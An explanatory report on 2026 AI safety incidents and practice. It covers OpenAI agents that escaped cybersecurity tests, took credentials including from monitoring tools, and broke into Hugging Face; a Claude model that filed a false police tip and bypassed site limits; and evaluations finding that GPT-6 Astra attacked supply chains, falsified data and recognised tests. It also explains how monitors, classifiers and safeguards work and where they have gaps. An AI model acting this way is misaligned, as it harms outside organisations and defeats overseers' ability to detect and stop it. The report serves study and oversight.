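A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service. Responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. On 5 July they took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and began closing the route the agents had used. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face.

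Restarting on 7 July was probably the most damaging mistake. Staff had repaired the flaw they knew about, but they had not found out why agents kept looking for flaws. If OpenAI had required them to explain, before restarting, what the agents were trying to do, someone might well have connected the crash with what the other team saw in May.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to their own agents. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

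OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made that estimate after studying the behaviour the monitors had to find.

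### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

OpenAI paused some kinds of work for longer than others. The longest pauses were in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Work | When it stopped | How it restarted |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym tests | From 19 July, with a complete block on 20 July | OpenAI left the test disabled |
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the incident | One at a time, after a separate review of each |
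| The research model behind most of the break-in | In stages, from 20 to 29 July | It did not; OpenAI locked away the weights |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | For two weeks | After OpenAI had strengthened and attacked its own research environments |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Under new safety and security requirements |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September | — |

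OpenAI needed more than a week to shut down one family of models, even with the whole company responding. Staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work with it, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more little-used copy. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents had also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from OpenAI's own monitoring tool. A company therefore has to keep the tools it uses to monitor and stop a model out of that model's reach.

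Besides the break-in, OpenAI paused because it had early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the break-in, might reach Critical capability in cybersecurity, the level at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a halt. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns. The written commitment may have helped, since OpenAI acted before it had a firm finding. But OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra where the work met the new security standard, so it interpreted its promise to halt development as covering only the work it could not yet protect.

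OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company would hold its largest run until it had more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted ten days later. The company described its new requirements in general terms, without a measurable standard, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence it considered enough. The restart could have been sound, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's judgement.

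### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new monitoring begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that models read and write. The detectors pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page safety, security and research staff at any hour. OpenAI expects these staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

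On 27 June a suspicious run set off an alert, but the people on call saw no need to stop it, so it continued. Under the new rule, staff would have to pause a run with such an alert unless they could show it was harmless. This makes the decision much easier for a junior employee working at night, who no longer has to be sure that something is wrong before pausing a run.

An hour could still pass between the system noticing something and a person stopping it. In July the agents took just under 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to high-level control across several groups of machines, so stopping them within an hour would have prevented much of the damage. Faster agents might do similar damage in less than an hour. OpenAI is therefore working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. OpenAI says in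 *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

Staff could still get into the habit of clearing alerts too quickly. Outsiders could judge this much better if OpenAI published how many of the most serious alerts it receives, how many lead to a pause, and how long each pause takes to carry out. Unannounced drills would let OpenAI measure that time even in a year with few or no real incidents.

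Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, which is the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. If a company spent $10 million running agents under this system, it would spend about $2 million more on monitoring them. Its total computing bill would rise by a smaller percentage, such as 10% if monitored inference had made up half the bill. OpenAI says the figure varies widely between kinds of work.

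The August rules require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker of the two models in the break-in. For Astra, they require monitoring of any use with tools. An outside test of OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps, and OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to more of its training runs and evaluations.

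### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July, the day before the alert that exposed OpenAI's agents, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of those pages was on the police site, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune.

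The police knew nothing about the AI model's bogus tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Detecting and reporting the tip had taken well over two months. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) covered the department's complaint about the delay.

Two days after the notice, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In some of the cases it describes, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got round a fee or access token to reach data. In others, Claude submitted sensitive forms, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal, and the behaviour as much less severe than four earlier incidents in which Claude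 models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to detect their incidents. OpenAI's decisive alert came eight days after its agents first got into Hugging Face's machines, and Hugging Face had already found the intrusion by then. Anthropic had trouble finding its four earlier incidents in old records. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three of them. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found no other case of similar or worse severity. That result doesn't rule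 out much less severe incidents, such as a false police tip, so a company could finish a search this large and still have people it needs to notify.

**Disclosure.** OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and the public a day later. It had little choice, since Hugging Face was already investigating. OpenAI's later account is unusually detailed, and METR and Redwood Research published a separate one on the models' behaviour. Anthropic notified every agency involved and briefed the White House, but it withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but they leave outsiders unable to check whether the impact really was minimal. They also don't explain the wait in Philadelphia, where the police pointed out that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".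 A company that has touched someone else's system should tell the owner as soon as it knows, even if the case looks trivial to the company. The law may not require this. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules might not cover the unreleased model behind most of the break-in.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely and has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting off access is a quick and reliable fix, though tests on imitation websites may reveal less about how a model will treat real ones. After the earlier incidents, Anthropic had also built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving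 our alignment and security efforts* says the classifier checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. It acts far faster than OpenAI's 30-minute rule, but a model that fills in a form on a website it has permission to visit is doing none of those things. OpenAI's rules have a different gap, because they apply to its more capable models and a small model like Claude Haiku 4.5 would fall below such a cut-off.

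The two companies found a similar cause, which was that agents had been given tasks they couldn't complete. Anthropic classes most of its cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Developers can remove some impossible tasks and reward models for reporting the rest, as OpenAI has begun to do. But they can't easily train away all persistence, because customers pay for agents that keep going when the work gets difficult.

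### What the pauses cost

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, mainly because of competition. The pauses that summer tested this reasoning on a small scale.

OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. Two weeks is about an eighth of the typical gap between a developer's major releases, which is roughly 110 days. The incident did not interrupt OpenAI's products, so the company kept its income, and by 1 September it considered Astra safe enough to release. The delay to the largest run may have set OpenAI back more, and its effects would take longer to appear.

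On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training, moved teams to other work and required each team to meet security criteria before returning to its usual job. OpenAI had no such restart conditions on 7 July.

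An early pause would probably have been much less disruptive. If OpenAI had stopped one test on 27 June, it would have lost some results and perhaps a few days. Instead it had to rebuild a computing cluster, give up two weeks of training, redirect staff and bring in outside investigators, and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena. Stopping the test would have given people two weeks to investigate what the agents were doing, though it might not have prevented the break-in, because later runs caused it and earlier training had already rewarded similar behaviour.

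These pauses are weaker evidence of how a company would handle a long halt. Neither company stopped entirely, and OpenAI acted after a public embarrassment, so its pause is little evidence of how it would treat a danger that only its own staff could see. To go a year without a new model, the developer with $1.5 billion in monthly revenue would need $6 billion in reserve even if it kept every customer, and it would probably lose some. Competition remains a strong argument against a halt that long, which is why some people in the industry want a slowdown that all developers share. But competition is a poor excuse for lacking an engineer with the authority to stop a run, a complete list of model copies or written conditions for restarting, because a company can have all of these without losing a day of training.

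## Deciding whether and how to release a model

A company that can secure a model and stop it in an emergency still has to decide who may use it. Once staff have a launch date, they tend to look for evidence that fits it, so a careful developer works through the decision in this order and picks the date last:

1. Test what the model can do, using versions that don't refuse.
2. Compare the results with the capability thresholds.
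3. Have skilled people attack the safeguards.
4. Write the safety case.
5. Weigh the residual risk against the benefit of releasing.
6. Choose the form of release.
7. Record who decided, on what evidence, and who objected.
8. Set the conditions for restricting or withdrawing the model.

Ability tests can mislead because a model that refuses dangerous questions looks less able than it is. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 questions on the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, well below the warning level of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The higher figure is an upper limit, since Astra would surely have got some of those questions wrong, but it is the better one to use because someone who gets past the refusals will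 have the model's full knowledge.

### What a safety case has to show

A safety case starts from a specific claim, such as "nobody will be able to build a biological weapon with the help of this service", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Stein-Perlman (2025) writes in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that a company can make this case by showing either that its model lacks the dangerous ability or that the model is safe even if it has the ability.

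In an argument from inability, the developer reasons that if experts with plenty of time can't get dangerous help from the model, a criminal probably can't either. The argument fails if the experts didn't try hard enough, or if the model deliberately did badly.

An argument from safeguards takes longer because it has to cover every route to the harm, including misuse of the company's service and theft of the model's weights. If the model can act by itself, the company also has to show that the model won't cause the harm without being asked.

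Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to rely on safeguards for biological risks. Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, had published decent evidence that their filters were robust. DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its filters, and he found xAI's claims dubious. He also concluded that the companies either did not claim to be secure against theft by hacker groups or made claims that were hard to believe. An attacker needs only to get past the filters or steal the model, so by this account none of the four had a complete safety case.

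### Forms of release

| Form | What speaks for it | What the company can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Few people can misuse the model, and testing can continue | Everything, unless the model breaks out or someone steals it |
| Selected partners | Defenders can fix weaknesses before attackers have the model | Access, by ending a few agreements |
| Vetted users | More researchers and defenders benefit, and the company knows who they are | Access, one account at a time |
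| General access with some functions held back | The public gets most of the benefit | Access, or any single function |
| General access | The widest benefit from a model the company still hosts | Access, though many customers will depend on it |
| Open weights | Users can run the model privately, adapt it and study it | Nothing |

Suppose a flaw in a model's filters lets criminals carry out 50 attacks a week. If the company hosts the model and repairs the flaw after three weeks, the flaw has led to 150 attacks. If the company has published the weights, it can't stop the attacks, which could reach 2,600 in a year at the same rate.

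The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees both benefits and risks in open weights. Users can keep their data private, and no supplier can change or withdraw a model they rely on. Some safety research also needs access to the weights. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a risk that nobody can reverse. The newest open models AISI tested had few working safeguards. One sometimes refused a hacking task, and the testers got round this by asking again.

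Even a hosted release is only partly reversible, because closing an account doesn't destroy the attack tools its owner has already made. This favours starting small and widening access later, since a company can't always narrow it again. A small trial is weak evidence about a large release, though, because a few dozen banks in a trial won't find the jailbreaks that millions of users would.

### The evidence that Astra was dangerous

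OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing that the model might be dangerous. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra did, and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks that summer.

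Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine V8 into working attacks. In one task, however, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate on this test was 31.5%, and it also found and used two zero-days.

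OpenAI's experts then gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official version. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it also took full control of the operating system in under 12 hours.

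Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Astra solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In its browser test, Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox. It still concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

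OpenAI's rating was cautious, because its definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems and its experts had demonstrated attacks on only two. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited Irregular's results to argue for a lower one. Astra stayed below OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology and below its High threshold for AI that improves itself.

### The evidence that Astra would behave

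OpenAI decided it had to guard against people using Astra to attack well-protected systems, and against Astra attacking them without anyone asking it to.

To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests, kept its filters and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Four outside firms attacked the safeguards with more information than an ordinary user would have, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for seriousness. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and took steps to block them, but it expects that some will always exist.

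OpenAI relied mainly on alignment to prevent attacks that no one had asked the model to make. One of its tests recreated the conditions behind the Hugging Face break-in by giving Astra extremely hard hacking tasks alongside a honeypot, a forbidden system that held another copy of the answer. Astra never made a substantial attack on the honeypot, while Sol did in 55.4% of attempts.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. At Astra's rate of about one in 1,600 tasks, a million such tasks a day for the public would produce about 630 serious flags. OpenAI cautions that the public's tasks differ from those of its staff, so this estimate is only a rough guide.

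Outside testers at AISI were less reassured. They put Astra in simulated hacking tests that appeared to have been given internet access by mistake. Astra sometimes attacked outsiders through the software supply chain, trying to slip malicious code into programs that others rely on. It invented identities and made honest contributions first to win developers' trust. It made such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out using it.

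On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra attacked its surroundings in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. That conflicts with the honeypot result, where Astra did far better than Sol. Astra often noted that the setting might be a simulation, so it might have behaved better in a real one. But AISI pointed out that other companies' models had attacked real surroundings after wrongly describing them as simulated.

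Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. However, in 41% of samples Astra mentioned that it might be in a test, and this rose to about half when it reasoned for longest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

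OpenAI disclosed most of this itself and warned that its monitor could miss misbehaviour or act too late. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. The news site Transformer noted that the company promised to withhold further scaling if monitoring declined beyond "a certain level" but did not define that level.

### Would a sceptical reviewer have approved it?

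OpenAI released Astra on its own judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In its announcements, OpenAI gave no figure for acceptable risk. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and its leadership decided, using an internal report that the public can read only in summary. OpenAI's president confirmed that the US government had tested the model and asked for no changes.

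A sceptical reviewer would probably accept much of OpenAI's case on misuse, because well-informed attackers had tested the safeguards, and OpenAI had held back the most dangerous functions and could restrict the rest at any time. The largest gap is theft, since OpenAI did not state which attackers its security could stop. Keeping the model internal would not have closed that gap, because the weights could still have been stolen.

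The case on misalignment is much weaker, and people disagreed about how to interpret its best result, a fall from a high rate of cheating to almost none. Ryan Greenblatt took this as a sign that OpenAI had covered up specific problems without changing the underlying motives. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the dispute in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, suspected that Astra had learned to recognise when it would get caught. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that the improvements came from general techniques that long predated the break-in, and that the company added the honeypot test afterwards.

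Another critic, Isaac King, objected that Mowshowitz would have treated any result as bad news. Mowshowitz answered that he would have welcomed a fall of up to 50–75% that matched the other evidence. The 53% fall on the replayed coding tasks fit that description, and he agreed that it looked more like real progress. It is therefore better evidence in OpenAI's favour than the perfect score the company publicised. But those tasks are ordinary office work, and the worst danger is what Astra might do during a difficult hacking task, where AISI did find problems.

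The strongest argument for releasing Astra is that customers would otherwise have kept using Sol, a less careful model. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, with the usual instructions to ask before risky actions, Sol caused unintended harm in 8% of cases and Astra in 3%. This argument holds for everyday mistakes, such as an unauthorised purchase, but is weaker for rare disasters, because Astra is far better at hacking and could do much more damage when it misbehaves.

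OpenAI's preparation also took longer than 27 days, since it had been strengthening its cybersecurity safeguards since at least February. The 27 days were long enough to establish what Astra could do, but too short for outsiders to work out how it would behave. AISI published its comparison of Astra with earlier models 25 days after the launch. If OpenAI had limited Astra to vetted users until then, the wait would have been 52 days instead of 27.

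A reviewer could reasonably have asked for that delay, and for a withdrawal condition. OpenAI's monitor can pause or end a single conversation, but the company did not say in any of its three announcements what would make it withdraw the whole model. It could have promised, for example, to restrict Astra to vetted users again if the rate of serious flags in public use reached twice the forecast, or if Astra broke into a real organisation's systems without permission. Transformer went further and called the launch irresponsible. That judgement is easier to justify for the unrestricted release than for a limited one, which would have given defenders the model while testing continued.

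### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic faced a similar choice and decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities". It gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card for a model it did not sell, and that the company announced no plans for a commercial release.

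The evidence again concerned hacking. *Overview*, a summary of that model card, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 84% of attempts to exploit the Firefox browser in a test, compared with 15.2% for Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement in multi-step attacks.

Anthropic's scaling policy no longer covered cyber operations and did not require the restriction. Outsiders therefore had no threshold for judging when the restriction should end.

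By June, Anthropic offered two versions of a newer model. Selected partners could use Claude Mythos 5, while the public got Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic did not design Mythos 5 to be "safe for general use", and that it warned customers that Fable's precautions were imperfect. Anthropic was therefore relying on better safeguards to justify a public release, instead of withholding access from the public as it had in April.

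Anthropic repeated the arrangement on 1 September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, within hours of OpenAI's announcement that Astra was Critical, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). By then the two companies had much the same policy of offering everyone a guarded model and limiting the most dangerous abilities to a chosen few. Anthropic had given partners a strong hacking model about two months before it sold a comparable one to the public, whereas OpenAI opened Astra to the public while its programme for advanced defensive work was still starting.

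### Releasing too early and withholding too long

A premature release will eventually become clear from the harm it causes, such as attacks that investigators trace to the model. But attackers hide their work, so the first confirmed case may come months late. An earlier sign is a serious jailbreak that outsiders find within days, which probably means the company's testing was too weak. The company can also compare real use with its forecast. OpenAI used replayed tasks to predict about one serious flag in 1,600 for its own staff, and a much higher rate in their actual use would mean the simulation had missed something.

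Withholding a model too long is harder to detect, because a hospital that loses its records to hackers will never learn that an unreleased model could have found the flaw first. The clearest sign that a developer is withholding a model too long is that someone else offers the same ability. This happened almost at once with Mythos Preview, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a complex simulated attack on a company, though the network had no active defences.

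That result weakens the case for a long restriction, but it doesn't show that the original decision was wrong. OpenAI hosted GPT-5.5 and could filter its answers, so criminals did not gain unrestricted use of it. An open model of similar strength would give them that. In mid-2026, AISI found that leading open models trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity. With that lag, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November, although AISI warned that the gap might not hold after such a large jump. Once criminals can download an equally capable open model, withholding a closed one prevents little misuse and mostly keeps it from defenders.

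Companies are more likely to release a model too early than too late. They see the sales they lose each day by waiting, while people outside the company bear much of the harm from a bad launch. But a restriction can also outlast its purpose, especially when no one has to defend it. A developer can prevent this by setting a date to review each restriction, when someone has to argue for keeping it, and by stating in advance what evidence would justify wider access.

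## Limiting misuse after release

Once a model is released to the public, it may have millions of users, and a few of them will want to do harm. Any single safeguard strict enough to stop those few would also block many honest users. Developers therefore use several safeguards, so that if a harmful request gets past one, another may stop it. Anthropic outlined such a plan in October 2024, before any of its models needed it, and OpenAI uses a similar approach for GPT-6 Astra.

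### The layers and the people who run them

Companies divide this work differently and publish little about staffing, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Layer | Who runs it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules | Policy and legal staff, with experts in biology and hacking | What customers may not do |
| Identity checks and access tiers | Staff who vet applicants | Who gets fewer restrictions, and for what work |
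| Refusal training | Researchers who train the model | Which requests the model should turn down |
| Filters on requests and answers | Engineers, advised by the same experts | How suspicious an answer must look before the system blocks it |
| Later review | Automated reviewers, then human analysts | Whether a series of requests adds up to abuse |
| Rewards for reported jailbreaks | Security staff and paid outsiders | Which reports earn money, and which to fix first |
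| Account action | Enforcement staff | Whether to restrict, suspend or ban a user |
| Threat sharing | Investigators | What to tell rivals, authorities and the public |

The usage rules come first because the other layers enforce them. The hard cases are dual-use requests, which serve both honest and harmful work. For example, OpenAI restricts help troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus, although vaccine researchers need the same help.

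OpenAI trained Astra with two refusal settings. Under the stricter one, used for accounts that look risky, Astra refuses most of the dual-use hacking work that the standard setting allows. For biology, OpenAI trains the refusals separately from the filters so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request.

The filters work in stages. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology or hacking. If it does, a slower model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In riskier settings, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as the model writes. If the model seems about to produce something harmful, the system holds back the text until a separate check clears or blocks it.

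Later review can be more thorough, because no customer is waiting for an answer. It can also connect requests that look harmless individually, which helps catch a careful attacker who spreads a job over several conversations or accounts. But reviewers need records, and many businesses don't want an AI company to keep theirs. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system for such customers that combines automated misuse monitoring with a promise to retain no data, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. Human investigators who review a case later will presumably have much less to examine under this system.

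Paying outsiders to report jailbreaks helps only if the developer fixes them quickly. Anthropic planned to retrain its filters on each new technique and, when that took too long, to adjust the model's instructions in the meantime. OpenAI has a team on call at all hours and is working with other companies on a common scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are.

Before banning a suspicious account, OpenAI can add monitoring, switch the account to the stricter setting, cut off advanced biology or hacking help, or invite the user to apply for trusted access. A business that builds an app on the model can also label the traffic from each of its users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without shutting down the app for everyone else.

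A person banned by one company can go to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model, and warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Companies can partly offset this by publishing what they find. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), Anthropic's published findings helped OpenAI connect a campaign to someone it had already banned.

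### A million false alarms

Suppose a developer receives a billion requests, and one in a million is harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That sounds like a good filter, but the totals are discouraging:

- Harmful requests: 1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000
- Harmful requests caught: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- Harmful requests missed: 50
- Harmless requests flagged: 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

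Even a filter with a low error rate will raise mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare enough, which is known as the base-rate problem. Suppose a filter screens a billion harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones. If it catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it raises 950 true alarms and a million false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. Catching every harmful request would add just 50 true alarms and leave the million false ones.

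If each alarm took an analyst ten minutes, reading them all would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 80 people. Automatically blocking every flagged request would require no analysts, but it would block a million honest requests to stop 950 harmful ones.

A second automated stage makes the job manageable. Suppose a slower and more expensive model checks only the flagged requests, with the same error rates as the first filter. It would pass on about 900 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, so nearly half of the remaining flagged requests would be harmful. Eight analysts could read them in a week. But the second stage would miss about 50 more harmful requests, bringing the total missed to nearly 100.

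This calculation optimistically assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If the first filter misclassifies a toxicology student's question, the second may well do so for the same reason. Reviewing whole accounts helps because it adds new information. The student will also have asked about exams and lecture notes, while someone planning an attack is likely to come back with one practical problem after another. Similarly, OpenAI worries less about a single bad answer on biological weapons getting through because it expects an attacker to need repeated help tailored to their problem.

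The base-rate problem is also the best argument for trusted access, because some users set off far more false alarms than others. A professional who tests banks' defences carries out attacks with the bank's permission, so their requests routinely look like an attacker's. If vetted professionals accounted for half of the million false alarms, moving them to a tier with its own rules would remove 500,000 alarms without weakening the filter for anyone else.

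### What the test scores measure

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap exists because OpenAI used automated attackers to write prompts that would get past its earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. But OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise one style of attack.

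OpenAI ran this test on the model alone, without filters or account checks, so the result is weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed against the whole system. The test also counts each prompt once, while real attackers try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The other safeguards have to detect such a person well before the twentieth attempt.

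Anthropic also reported in January 2025 that the first version of its classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of automatically written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while raising refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A year later it reported that a newer version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Refusing less ordinary traffic also helps safety, because a company is under much less pressure to loosen a filter that its customers rarely notice.

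Stricter safeguards usually hinder some legitimate use too. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI warned that its extra safety checks for hacking, which are separate from the refusals in the 91.5% figure, would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. This could happen even to tasks with no obvious connection to security, particularly when an agent runs for a long time. OpenAI expected more of this disruption at launch than it ultimately wants, but it did not estimate how often it would occur.

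None of these tests measures residual risk. SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that answers counted as failures can differ greatly in risk. The tests also don't show whether a company keeps its safeguards switched on. In 2025 Stein-Perlman thought some companies' protections against misuse looked adequate when enabled, but couldn't tell whether they were always enabled. Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the share of live requests they wrongly block and the usual time between an account's first serious violation and its ban.

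### How trusted access works

Anthropic's 2024 plan had two criteria for relaxing its safeguards for a partner: the partner's overall trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended work. A company needs to consider both, because even a respected university may have no good reason to ask about making a toxin more stable, and a stranger's reason may be excellent but impossible to verify.

OpenAI has separate programmes for hacking and biology. Security teams can apply to the hacking programme as organisations. Individuals can apply after verifying their identity, and must also turn on stronger account protection. The biology programme is only for organisations, and OpenAI reviews both the institution and the proposed use. Excluding individuals is probably safer, since a laboratory has its own safety officers, but it leaves out independent researchers.

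Astra will do much more for approved users. On tests of building a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a software flaw is a real danger, it completed 2.4% of tasks for ordinary users and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for vetted defenders. On simulated attacks like those companies commission against themselves, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Some limits remained even with this access, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate test made up of many kinds of hacking requests. Monitoring also continues for vetted users.

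OpenAI has sometimes gone further and built separate models for this group. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes GPT-5.4 Cyber, which OpenAI trained to be better at hacking and less restricted, and offered to vetted defenders. A separate model can suit defenders' work better, but losing control of it is more dangerous than losing control of a public model with a few filters relaxed.

Vetting establishes who someone is when they apply. A trustworthy engineer can later change jobs, lend a password to a colleague or click on a phishing link. The threats OpenAI plans for include stolen accounts and work outside the approved purpose. A company therefore needs to recheck vetted users periodically and compare what they do with what they said they would do.

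### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

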